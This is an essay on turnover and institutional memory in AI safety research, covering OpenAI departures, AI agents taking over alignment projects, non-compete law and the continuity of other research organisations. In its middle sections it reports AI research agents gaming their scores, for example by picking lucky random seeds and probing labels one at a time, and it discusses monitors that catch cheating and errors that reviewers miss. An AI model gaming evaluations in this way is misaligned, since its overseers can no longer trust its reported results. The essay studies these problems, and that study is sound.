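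Agarwal's term should have ended in early 2026, and she left OpenAI that July. Public reports don't seem to show who succeeded her or whether the two worked together first. The rotation would preserve knowledge only if the outgoing leader stayed for a while, or if the group recorded why it had approved or rejected each set of safeguards. Obsolete names five employees, besides Sam Altman, who joined OpenAI's separate Safety and Security Committee when it began in May 2024. Eleven months later, only two of them still had the same or similar jobs at the company.

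Dismissals usually allow no overlap between a researcher and their successor. According to 程, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups examining its systems. Someone else then had to learn what those groups had asked for and what the company had already told them.

### David Robinson's departure

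David Robinson's job at OpenAI was explaining its safety work to the public. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). 程 adds that Robinson led a team and was the main author of the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which sets out what OpenAI must do when a model becomes dangerously capable. He resigned at the start of October 2026, and OpenAI had not announced a successor when the news broke.

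Robinson called himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" in an essay for The Atlantic, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). That is plausible even after only three and a half years, because at the growth and departure rates estimated earlier for OpenAI, fewer than 5% of its current staff would have been there longer.

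Whoever takes over has more to work from than most successors, because all 12 reports and the framework are public and members of his team can explain how they produced the reports. Guidance on judging borderline cases is likely to be missing. For example, the report on Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research tool, described it as close to the company's "High" threshold for biology, meaning it could almost give a non-expert real help with a known biological threat. To use that wording consistently, a new author would need to know how strong the test results had to be before the team chose "close to" over "below".

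Shortly before he left, Robinson was recruiting OpenAI's first Safety Transparency Editor, who would have managed each report from start to publication. If he had hired one a year earlier, that person could have watched him make several of these decisions. In July, Saachi Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke as interim head of safety systems. This change preserved more continuity because Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI, according to Gizmodo.

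Robinson did not write about handovers, but he described conditions that would make a good one difficult. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". People that busy are also unlikely to record the reasons for last month's decisions. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), his main complaint was about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge.

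He wanted the labs to copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). The same principle would mean that no line of research depended on one person's memory. Nuclear organisations don't always manage this themselves. American weapons plants lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank. OpenAI replied that it was improving security and monitoring and would hold back models when necessary, but it did not address staffing.

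### Leaving unfinished work to future AI

If AI systems will soon do alignment research, one of them may take over a departing researcher's project. Vladimir Nesov (2025) used this possibility in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* to defend research that people could not finish for decades. He was writing about short timelines, but his argument applies just as well to someone who expects to leave before their project is done.

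Nesov assumed that future AIs doing research will need to be told what to work on. People can direct them only towards lines of research that somebody already understands well enough to describe. Partial progress widens that choice, so even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can be useful as a prompt. Without such an agenda, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what matters. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability and methods of controlling untrusted AI could plausibly be useful soon anyway.

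One objection to his post came from Nikola Jurkovic, who pointed out that somebody has to tell the AI to continue the work. If lab leaders don't respect an agenda, they probably won't give it any of their AI workforce, and the earlier effort will be wasted. He concluded that researchers should work on their credibility as well as their theories. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that outsiders can direct the research themselves as long as one leading lab sells access to its models.

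Lucas Teixeira answered that labs might keep most of their computing power for their own projects, and Thane Ruthenis answered that they might stop selling their best models once these became dangerous or more profitable to use in-house. Labs do hold models back; Constantin reports that around the time Robinson left, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model because it failed the company's own safety tests. If labs routinely withheld models, the agent foundations researchers who left MIRI would be in a weak position because they no longer have a large employer to argue for them.

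Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but thought that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Time spent on theory also takes time away from work on current models or policy. He worried that a flawed agenda could steer later AI systems in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov.

His estimate helps clarify the disagreement. Suppose a year of theoretical work is worth 10 if people have decades to finish it and 1 if they can only leave it to AI, while a year of practical safety work is worth 3 in either case. Theory is the better choice if the chance of having decades is above 22%. Someone with Nesov's view would value theory left to an AI successor at much more than 1. If that value were 3 or more, theory would be at least as good as practical work whatever the timelines.

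A commenter called Haiku made the most basic objection, that the AI may itself be misaligned. Nesov's argument is strongest if AI is capable enough to do the research and trustworthy enough to follow the agenda, but not wise enough to choose a good one without help. If nobody can trust its results, a better prompt does not solve the problem. Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, suggested that the most valuable things to prepare are therefore ways to check whether an approach works. A departing researcher could also follow that advice by writing down what result would show that the idea is wrong.

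### Waiting until engineering is cheaper

In the same discussion, Jurkovic recommended postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. If a team spends two years building software, AI agents might be able to build most of it by the end of the second year. The case for waiting has become stronger since then. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, an AI research agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for its experiments, while human researchers received $150.

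Suppose a project is pure engineering and would take four years at today's speed, but AI doubles the team's speed every year. If the team starts after t years, it finishes at the time T that satisfies

(2^T − 2^t) / ln 2 = 4

A team that starts now and adopts each new tool finishes in 23 months. If it waits 18 months before starting, it finishes 30 months from now but does only 12 months of work. Waiting therefore delays the result by seven months and frees 11 months of everyone's time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how urgent the result is.

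If a lab postpones a project for 18 months, there is a 26% chance, at OpenAI's estimated leaving rate, that the person who had the idea will leave in that time. The lab therefore needs to write down the idea before the wait begins, including why it seemed promising and what would count as success. Waiting also makes little sense for work that is slow for other reasons, such as following a model's behaviour through a year of further training. People who don't build the early versions also won't learn what tends to go wrong with them.

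### Nine Claude agents and a two-year-old problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published results from Wen and colleagues, who had given AI agents a research problem that had already moved between labs. OpenAI's Superalignment team had introduced the problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in 2023. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of the five authors, had also co-written OpenAI's paper.

They used two small open Qwen models, a weak teacher with about 0.5 billion parameters and a strong student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of task on which the 2023 team had done worst. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research. Their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels.

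Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own protected workspace and could share findings on a forum, store code for the others and send predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents chose their own ideas and experiments. Over five days and 800 cumulative hours, they recovered 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

In one of their simpler methods, the agents checked whether examples that the strong model represented similarly internally had the same weak label. If an example's label differed from those of similar examples, it was probably a mistake. The agents trained the student on the half of the examples that did best on this and a few related checks, which recovered 75% of the gap.

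The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they also spent only about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, their time would have cost about $17,000, almost as much as the agents, which got a far better score.

People still gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction at the start, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each example received. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had. This modestly supports Nesov, since even a vague direction from a person helped. But a fixed sequence of steps made the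 agents' work worse.

### Where the results failed to transfer

Wen and colleagues tested the two best methods on new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer code. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, which was still twice the human result. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and the model was much weaker at judging code.

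The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had recovered 78% of the gap, so the method that recovered 97% may never have been tested at that scale. The researchers suspected that the small gain was partly due to their simple way of reading the model's preferences. They also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

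The agents tried to game the score in several ways:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked, so neither the teacher nor the student was needed.
- Some trained the same model with many random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next.
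- Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which told them the correct label.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The team disqualified the cheating entries it found, but limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours. Because the agents could check their score as often as they liked, the 97% figure is probably somewhat too high even without deliberate cheating.

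### The August follow-up

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the experiment to ten common faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get past safeguards. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to develop training methods for a small open model. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

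Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. Anthropic reported that, on deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, and six researchers' methods closed 20%. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

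Agents given a researcher's written idea as a starting point got similar results in 30 runs to agents without one in another 30. For tasks like these, a departing researcher's best idea may add little to what an AI successor can find in the published literature. Nesov had in mind theoretical subjects with far less literature and no score, so the result does not refute him.

The agents had to leave the models' general abilities intact, but the check for this was fairly weak. The models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all ten. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those attempts, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

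In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. The fully trained version that Anthropic released had closed 72%.

These agents' work was also a small test of institutional memory. Each agent began every attempt in a new session, with no memory of the last one except what was in a file, as if the whole staff had left after every experiment. The work continued because each agent recorded what it had tried and how it had scored, and posted its results and code to a shared forum.

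They also had to write a short paper before each attempt that gave the motivation, method, data and settings but no results. The system then locked the text so that an agent could not invent a better reason for the attempt afterwards. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if it left out anything a reader would need to repeat the work. Few human researchers would accept this much writing for a 30-minute training run, but a lab could reasonably ask for it once a month.

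Chen and colleagues tested how much the records mattered by removing them. Without the shared forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on flattery instead of 23.3%. Without the initial survey of earlier research, the figure fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each condition only once, so the differences could be due to chance. The April team had also found that agents did better with a full copy of everyone's findings than with a search tool, because they came across useful results they would not have known to search for. New human employees who rely on a search tool miss useful results for the same reason.

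### What a score does not test

These experiments provide little evidence about whether AI could take over a project whose reasons nobody wrote down. The agents could use trial and error instead of judgement because a server returned results within hours, so they never needed to know why an earlier researcher had rejected an idea. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single, objective measure of success, and acknowledged that most alignment problems don't have one. Another version of the August study has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

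Most of the unwritten judgement in April went into designing the test, which people did. Leike and Kirchner had worked on the problem since 2023. The team removed patterns in the data that would have made cheating easy, decided that running the code did not count as a solution, and kept mathematics and code for later checks because the agents had found too many shortcuts there. An AI system that took over a project after its staff had left would have to make those decisions itself.

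In the invented case described earlier, a researcher removed 40 prompts because the model recognised them as a test. An agent scored on the precision of the result would gain by putting them back. A careful agent might read the model's reasoning on those prompts and work out why the researcher had removed them. Today's systems may well be able to do this, but neither experiment tested it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and Buhl, 2026) explains why mistakes of this kind would be hard to catch. Training pushes AI agents away from errors reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. They may not look like human mistakes, and some may depend on arguments people can't follow. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so if nine of them agree on why a former employee dropped an idea, that is much weaker evidence than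 nine independent opinions.

The researcher who made the original decisions can best catch such errors, so a lab should test an AI successor before that person leaves. It could give an agent the project's records and ask it 20 questions, such as why the team abandoned a method or which result the team trusted least. The departing researcher would mark the answers and add any missing information to the records. After 20 departures, the lab would have 400 marked answers, enough for a first estimate of how much an AI system can recover from the records alone.

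## Employment terms and organisations that can hold a long project

A lab can also try to keep its researchers until a project is finished, either by limiting where they may work next or by paying them to stay. Another option is to move the project to a different kind of organisation. Start-ups, universities and government institutes also lose people, but for different reasons, and some cope better than others.

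### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

A non-compete clause in an employment contract stops someone from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. It goes further than a confidentiality agreement, which restricts only what the person may reveal. Marx and Fleming explain in *Non-compete Agreements* that companies often want both because an employer can rarely tell whether a former employee is keeping its secrets, but can easily find out where that person works.

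A non-compete clause also stops people from using skills they had before they took the job. One speech-recognition specialist with a doctorate and 20 years' experience told Marx that in a year and a half her employer had added perhaps 2% to what she knew. Because of the clause, she ended up doing data entry.

Nolan reports that Google DeepMind bars some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months and pays their normal salary while they do no work, an arrangement known in Britain as garden leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* adds that DeepMind used these noncompete clauses especially for people on important projects such as Gemini, and that some senior researchers had to wait a full year. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked. "That's forever in AI." It is not publicly known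 how many safety researchers have such clauses.

DeepMind can use non-competes because it is headquartered in London. California has refused to enforce them since the nineteenth century. With a few exceptions, the state voids any contract that stops someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, so they can't use non-competes to hold most of their staff. Companies there have to rely on confidentiality agreements and the courts. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

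English courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. According to the law firm Blake Morgan, the government consulted in 2020 on making employers pay people while a non-compete restricts them, and in 2023 it proposed a three-month limit on non-competes instead, but neither proposal became law before the 2024 election.

The next government opened a new consultation in November 2025. The options included a complete ban, as in California, and a ban below a salary threshold, which Global Workplace Insider (2025) says could be £125,140. Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses* describes a combined option, with a ban below the threshold and a three-month limit above it. The competition authority, the CMA, argued for reform because economic growth depends partly on people being able to change jobs. None of the options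 seems to have become law by 30 October 2026, when The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026) still described clauses that stop workers from joining rivals for months.

A ban below £125,140 would probably do little for DeepMind's senior researchers, who are likely to earn more. The combined option would cut a twelve-month clause to three months. DeepMind might still be able to delay people for longer through notice periods, depending on how Parliament wrote the law.

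### What happened when Michigan lifted its ban

The best-known evidence on whether non-competes keep people in their jobs comes from Michigan, which apparently lifted its ban on them by mistake. The ban dated from 1905. In March 1985 the legislature repealed it along with several other old statutes while reforming the state's antitrust law. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis don't mention non-competes. "We backed our way into it," a Michigan lawyer recalled. Other lawyers soon noticed the change and told their clients.

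This made Michigan a good natural experiment, because the state had not changed the law in response to conditions in the job market. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors from Michigan and ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a job change whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. They found 27,478 such changes within a state and compared the trend in Michigan with that in the other states.

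Suppose job changes rose by 30% in the other states but by only 20% in Michigan. Michigan's inventors would be moving more often than before, but about 8% less often than if they had followed the trend elsewhere (1.2/1.3 = 0.92). The real data had a similar pattern after 1985, when mobility in Michigan did not fall in absolute terms but did fall relative to the other states.

The study appeared in a journal in 2009 as *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, and Marx and Fleming later gave its main result as an 8.1% relative fall in mobility. The 2008 draft estimated a larger fall of 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry. It also found that mobility fell more for people in narrow technical fields, by a further 12.4% for each standard deviation of specialisation. The University of Michigan's *Locked in* describes a separate analysis of US employment records that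 supports an effect at the lower end of these estimates. The analysis estimated that if California began to enforce non-competes as strictly as Florida, technology workers would stay in their jobs 7.5% longer, relative to other workers.

The table applies the Michigan estimates to an imaginary lab that starts with OpenAI's estimated leaving rate but is somewhere that enforces non-competes.

| Fall in the leaving rate | Chance of staying four years | Average stay of a new hire |
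|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 60 months |
| 8.1% | 48% | 65 months |
| 19.8% | 53% | 75 months |
| 19.8%, and a further 12.4% for a specialist | 57% | 85 months |

Alignment researchers are specialists, and many of the employers who want their skills are competitors, so the last row could be the closest match if the draft's estimates are right. The effect may also have been larger than the study's average for people who had signed a non-compete, because patents don't show who had signed one. But DeepMind pays people while they wait out a non-compete, so they have much less reason to stay than people who would lose a year's income by leaving.

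The study also tracks job changes through patents, so it misses any job where the inventor patented nothing, and it can't distinguish people who resigned from people who lost their jobs. The effect may also have faded. On a scale from 1 to 10, the lawyer quoted above rated how easily Michigan employers could enforce a non-compete as 1 before the repeal, 8 just after it, and 4 to 6 later, once judges had grown tired of such cases.

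### The cost of a year out

A non-compete can slow departures from a safety project and still leave the field with less safety research. Of DeepMind's recent leavers, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If each of them had had to wait twelve months, the field would have lost an average of about seven months of work per leaver across all leavers. With a six-month wait, the average loss would have been nearly four months.

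On the 8.1% estimate, the clause keeps a new hire at the lab for about five months longer. Without the clause, the researcher would have spent those months working at another lab, so the field gains continuity on the old project but no additional research. It also loses seven months in which the researcher does nothing. On the 19.8% estimate, the clause adds 15 months for the same loss, which could be worth it if the project is important and would be hard for anyone else to finish.

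Some people who leave a field because of a non-compete never return to it. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who signed a non-compete and then changed jobs also left the industry. They reported lower pay, fading skills and lost contacts. Their former employers had not sued any of them, but the possibility of a lawsuit was enough to make them leave. A safety researcher facing a year's wait might likewise take a job in another field. But a non-compete that covers only commercial rivals could push researchers towards universities, evaluators and government institutes, which often struggle to compete with the labs on pay.

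Non-competes can also damage institutional memory at the lab that uses them. Some of Marx's interviewees hid their new jobs from former colleagues, and one described an employer that kept such people out of its phone directory. If a researcher hides this way after leaving, their successor can't call to ask why a test leaves out 40 prompts.

The clauses could also weaken the incentive to start long projects. In the earlier example, raising the chance of staying four years from 45% to 48% lowers the portability a long project needs by only two percentage points, from 64% to 62%. If a year's wait lowers the actual portability of unfinished work by more than that, which seems likely in such a fast-moving field, the clauses make the long project less attractive.

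Researchers can also avoid non-competes by choosing where to live. After 1985, Michigan lost inventors to states that didn't enforce the clauses, and the most productive ones were especially likely to go. Someone choosing between labs in London and San Francisco has a similar reason to prefer California. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation across American states, most of all for the most novel patents. The paper suggests the likely reason is that less knowledge passed between companies.

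A lab that pays people during their leave could at least use that time for a better handover. If the researcher spent the first two months answering a successor's questions about the old project, the lab would get the overlap it normally finds too expensive. The researcher would need access to the old project's files but not to the company's new plans.

Paying people to stay avoids the lost year, but few safety organisations could match OpenAI's reported offers to staff whom Safe Superintelligence wanted to hire. These included bonuses of over $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more.

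### Start-ups that depend on their founders

Founding a company gives a researcher control over the budget, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike lacked at OpenAI. But larger labs can still hire the company's staff.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Andrew Tulloch, one of its co-founders, left for Meta later that year. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, an early member of the team. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Murati told staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's head of applications said she did not share that concern. At least two other researchers left that week.

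In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former head of safety systems, resigned from another company she had co-founded, becoming its fourth co-founder to leave within a year. According to Axios, she said being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI.

Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons for the earlier departures. New companies can't pay as much cash as established labs, their shares are riskier, and they may have trouble getting enough chips. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines thought money was the main reason, but also mentioned frustration about what products the company would make. That frustration had apparently eased before the January departures, which makes it a weaker explanation. Thinking Machines does general AI research, so the departures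 are evidence about start-ups, not about alignment projects in particular.

Safe Superintelligence is closer to an alignment project. Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI and raised $1 billion that year. He said the company might not release any product until it had found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe. A team there should face fewer of the deadlines that keep safety projects short at the large labs. But its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

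The company survived, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Gross had run the business and Sutskever had the research plan, so losing Sutskever would probably have damaged the research much more. Any long project there still depends heavily on him. It also depends on investors willing to wait, since the company had not released a model by January 2026. The company has published so little that an outsider could not tell whether a successor would have enough to continue from.

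### A research line at one university

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, has pursued one line of research for about a decade. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has taught at Berkeley since 1986, founded it in 2016. The research funder Open Philanthropy gave it two five-year grants, about $5.6 million at the start and another $11.4 million in 2021. The money supported the centre as a whole, so its members could change direction without applying for a new grant.

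One of the centre's main ideas is the assistance game, in which a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows. The system has to work out the goal from what the person does, which gives it a reason to remain uncertain and accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, described the idea with Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in 2016. In 2025 another student, Cassidy Laidlaw, and colleagues published *AssistanceZero*, which trained an AI assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without being told what they wanted to build. Russell and Dragan worked on both papers.

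If a doctorate takes five and a half years, about 18% of students leave each year, the same as the estimated rate for OpenAI's staff. But everyone knows roughly when a student will finish, new students overlap with older ones, and the professor usually stays. A lab could arrange predictable departures and overlap more easily than it could keep a research leader for as long, because no frontier lab offers researchers a permanent post.

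Universities have trouble keeping people too. Dragan, for example, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. A university group also can't normally train or inspect the most capable models, so it suits theory and small experiments better than projects such as a four-year study of how one lab's models learn to game their tests. The centre also needs its funder to renew its grant. A five-year grant lasts longer than most alignment researchers at a lab can expect to keep the same manager, but a second one from 2021 would run out in 2026.

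### Government institutes

Government institutes don't need to sell a product or please investors, but they depend on politicians. The US institute that tests advanced models began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on standards and innovation than on safety, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

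In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, would take over temporarily.

The Associated Press reported that in November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, ABC News, 2026). Other staff had also left. Congress had been asking since August why the reports on AI models had stopped. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

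The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that political pressure could change or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

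A team can continue its tests without a director, but a multi-year project needs someone to defend its budget, and a director who leaves after three months cannot do that for long. The halt in publication may do more lasting harm. When a researcher leaves a lab, outsiders can still build on the published papers, but only people inside government can see the centre's recent results. If those people leave, their successors will have to find the results in internal files.

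The UK's AI Security Institute has been steadier, at least in its research on debate, which continued after the government changed in 2024 and the institute was renamed in 2025. The institute does not seem to publish a turnover rate for its researchers, so it is unclear whether they stay longer than people at the labs. Its larger budget helps, but pay is likely to be a problem for any public body that competes with companies offering millions.

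### How DARPA manages with short tenures

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, has high turnover on purpose. Its programme managers, who choose and oversee the research it funds, usually serve for three to five years. If they serve four years on average, a quarter of them leave every year, a higher rate than the estimate for OpenAI. Yet the agency has operated since 1958 and has supported some lines of research for decades.

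*Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, argues that the model depends on a flexible organisation and on giving each manager a lot of authority. Managers design their own programmes and select projects, and they need not follow a review panel's average score. They stay closely involved in the projects and can change a project's goals or stop paying for it. A new manager can therefore start something ambitious quickly, which matters when they have only four years.

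Short tenures among DARPA's managers do less damage because universities and companies do the research under contract. Their researchers can stay when a manager leaves, and they keep the code, the equipment and the tacit knowledge. The contracts also record what each team has promised to deliver and by when, so a new manager can look this up. The agency knows when a manager's term will end and can look for a successor in advance.

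The ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, is a good example of a project that continued through frequent changes of leadership. J. C. R. Licklider ran ARPA's computing office from 1962 to 1964 and wrote a memo in 1963 about connecting distant computers. Ivan Sutherland succeeded him. Robert Taylor, Sutherland's deputy, took over in 1966 and started the network project. He recruited Lawrence Roberts to manage it, and Roberts succeeded him in 1969, the year the first computers were connected. Four people led the office in seven years, but the last two had worked there under their predecessors, and the universities that would use the network continued their own research throughout.

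Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits only some research, namely work with a clear mission on early-stage technologies that could improve a lot, in areas where the usual sources of money and ideas work badly. Alignment research fits much of this description because its purpose is clear, many of its methods are new, and competing labs have a reason to underspend on safety work that would benefit everyone.

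But alignment research lacks several of the conditions that let DARPA do without long tenures:

- **Researchers who stay.** Many of the people with the most relevant experience work at frontier labs, where they change jobs about as often as DARPA's managers do. If the manager and the researchers both leave, nobody keeps the tacit knowledge.
- **Access to what they study.** DARPA can pay a university to build a new sensor. It can't make a company hand over an unreleased model, and the most useful experiments may require changing how such a model is trained.
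- **Milestones that mean something.** A manager can check whether a network carries messages between two computers. Oversight methods for future models have no such test yet, so a new manager would have trouble deciding which projects to stop.
- **A customer.** The armed forces may buy what DARPA's contractors develop. A safety method helps only if the labs adopt it, and they may refuse if it delays a release.

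The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, modelled partly on DARPA, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. It launched the programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a programme director with a limited term. The programme aims to develop mathematical tools for proving that an AI system will stay within agreed safety limits. This is a sensible choice for such an agency because outside researchers can do much of the work without a lab's private models, and someone who never met a proof's author can check it.
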